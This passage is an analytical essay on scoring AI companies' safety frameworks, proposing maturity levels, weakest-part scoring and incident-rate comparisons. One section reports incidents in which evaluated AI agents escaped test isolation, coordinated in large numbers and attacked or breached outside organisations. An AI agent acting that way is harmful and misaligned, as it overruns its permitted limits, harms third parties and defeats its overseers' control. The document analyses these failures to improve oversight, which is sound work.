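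The ranking also depends on what the evaluators measure. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond written policies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that it ranked third. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

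Good wording can also hide poor practice. xAI scored 75% for reporting its risks publicly, although it had promised to share its test results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

### The incidents of July 2026

The two companies at the top of the table later had serious failures during their own evaluations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the company's AI agents probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

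On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The companies had promised several protections in their published frameworks. Besides the halt to development at the Critical threshold, OpenAI called for independent security audits once a model reached the High threshold. Anthropic made its commitment to pause in the earlier version of its policy, which SaferAI scored, and also promised procedures for incidents there, such as restricting access to a model. It had replaced that version before the evaluations in question.

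These promises mainly cover catastrophes and model theft, so it is hard to say that either company broke a specific one. The scoring criteria have a similar gap. They measure how well a company protects its models from theft, but none specifically covers whether its test environments keep agents out of other people's computers. A company could have earned full marks for its written security measures and still have had these incidents.

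The incidents don't show that the ranking is reversed either. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models and probably test them more than most other companies do. Suppose one developer runs a million agent tests a year and has three break-ins, while another runs 10,000 and has none. At the first developer's rate, the second would expect only 0.03 break-ins, so its clean record is almost no evidence about its safety. Some companies may also have had break-ins they didn't notice or disclose.

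The dates measure practice more directly than the policies do. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. An assessor could compare that delay with those in other incidents to see whether the delays get shorter.

### Evidence that an outsider can check

A maturity model for AI safety would have to define each level by what a company does and specify what evidence an assessor should see. For example, a level could require that, within the past six months, people from outside the team tried to reach other systems from the test environment, and that the company recorded every attempt and fixed any weaknesses they found. The assessor could then read the record and repeat some of the attempts. A requirement such as "the company isolates its agents adequately" would leave too much to opinion.

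The assessors should not depend on the company for a favourable result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives seven of the 12 companies 0% for internal audit, and all 12 score 0% for a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The scope of an outside review matters too. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed promised a review about once a year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. Reviewers could confirm that staff had completed every required test without checking whether the tests were any good.

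Two teams of assessors should also independently score some of the same companies, since Dotan and colleagues expected evaluators to disagree widely. If one team puts a company at level 2 and the other at level 4, the definitions of the levels need more work before anyone bases a decision on the result. Few companies may volunteer for this, so a law or a large customer would probably have to require it.

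### An average and a weakest part

The assessors should publish both an average and the lowest score on any critical practice. An average shows general progress, but a company can raise it by improving whatever is easiest. A company that scores 5 on nine practices and 1 on stopping a system that has gone wrong would average 4.6, even though it is poorly prepared for an emergency.

The lowest score alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, all topics count equally, so failing to document how the team prepared its data affects the grade as much as having no way to turn the system off. With 82 ratings, almost any company will have a weak one, so very different companies may get the same grade. A better method would apply the weakest-part rule to a short list of practices whose failure could cause serious harm by itself. For an AI agent, the list might include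 isolation during tests, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

Scores for even broad areas can rank companies differently from overall scores. Anthropic has the highest overall score in SaferAI's evaluation, but OpenAI ranks first when companies are compared by their weakest area, with 28% to Anthropic's 21%.

### Whether higher levels mean fewer failures

Nobody has yet shown that AI companies with higher maturity scores have fewer accidents. To find out, a regulator would need to record incidents and exposure for companies at different levels.

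Suppose ten companies at level 2 and ten at level 4 each run a million agent tasks. If the first group has four serious incidents and the second has two, the difference means little, because chance alone would give the first group at least four of the six about one time in three. If the figures were 40 and 20, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a hundred. These calculations assume that the incidents are independent. The regulator therefore also needs a rule for counting them, because the attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700.

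Better companies may also find a larger share of their own failures. In another invented example, a level 2 company has 100 incidents and notices 20, while a level 4 company has 50 and notices 40. The level 4 company therefore reports twice as many incidents, even though it has half as many. A regulator could reduce this distortion by relying on harms that outsiders can detect, such as break-ins that the victims report. It could also plant harmless test failures and measure how many each company finds.

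Even a clear difference in incident rates between levels might have another cause. For example, richer companies might both score higher and make safer kinds of product. Tracking the same companies as they move up the levels would be more informative. If their incident rates didn't fall, the regulator should change the levels, because companies would be spending money on practices that don't reduce incidents.

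### An illustrative ladder for estimating residual risk

The ladder below covers only this practice. It is an invented illustration, not an existing standard. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer does | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the remaining risk in words | A dated statement of who could suffer what harm |
| 2 | Measures how often the system fails in tests | Complete test records, including failed and abandoned tests |
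| 3 | Estimates harm per unit of use and gives a range | Usage records, assumptions and evidence of what happens after a failure |
| 4 | Has outsiders reproduce the estimate | Their calculations and any disagreements |
| 5 | Corrects its estimates using incidents and near misses | Earlier predictions, later results and the changes made |

As in nuclear regulation, the required level should depend on what could go wrong. Again, the choices are invented.

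| Worst plausible harm | Required level |
|---|---|
| Annoyance or a small loss | 1 |
| Serious injury or loss to one person at a time | 3 |
| Many deaths from one failure or attack | 4 before release, then 5 within a year |

The wallpaper firm could meet its requirement with a short written statement. The intensive-care firm would need level 4, because a faulty update could harm patients in many hospitals at once. It couldn't reach level 5 before release, but it could start in a few hospitals where doctors check every dose, then use the errors they catch to correct its estimate before expanding.

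Reaching the required level would only mean that the regulator should take a developer's estimate seriously. The regulator would still have to compare that estimate with a risk threshold. For the dosing assistant in the earlier examples, the limit is five hospital admissions per million questions. At level 2, its developer has only a failure rate from tests, which the regulator can't compare with that limit.

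At level 3, the developer estimates two admissions per million, with a range from 0.5 to 8. The best estimate is within the limit but the top of the range is not, so a cautious regulator would ask for better evidence or a safer product. If a new filter halved every figure, the range would run from 0.25 to 4 and the assistant would pass. The developer would still be at level 3, even though its product was twice as safe. If it later reached level 5 without changing the assistant, patients would be no safer, but the regulator would have better reason to believe the estimate.
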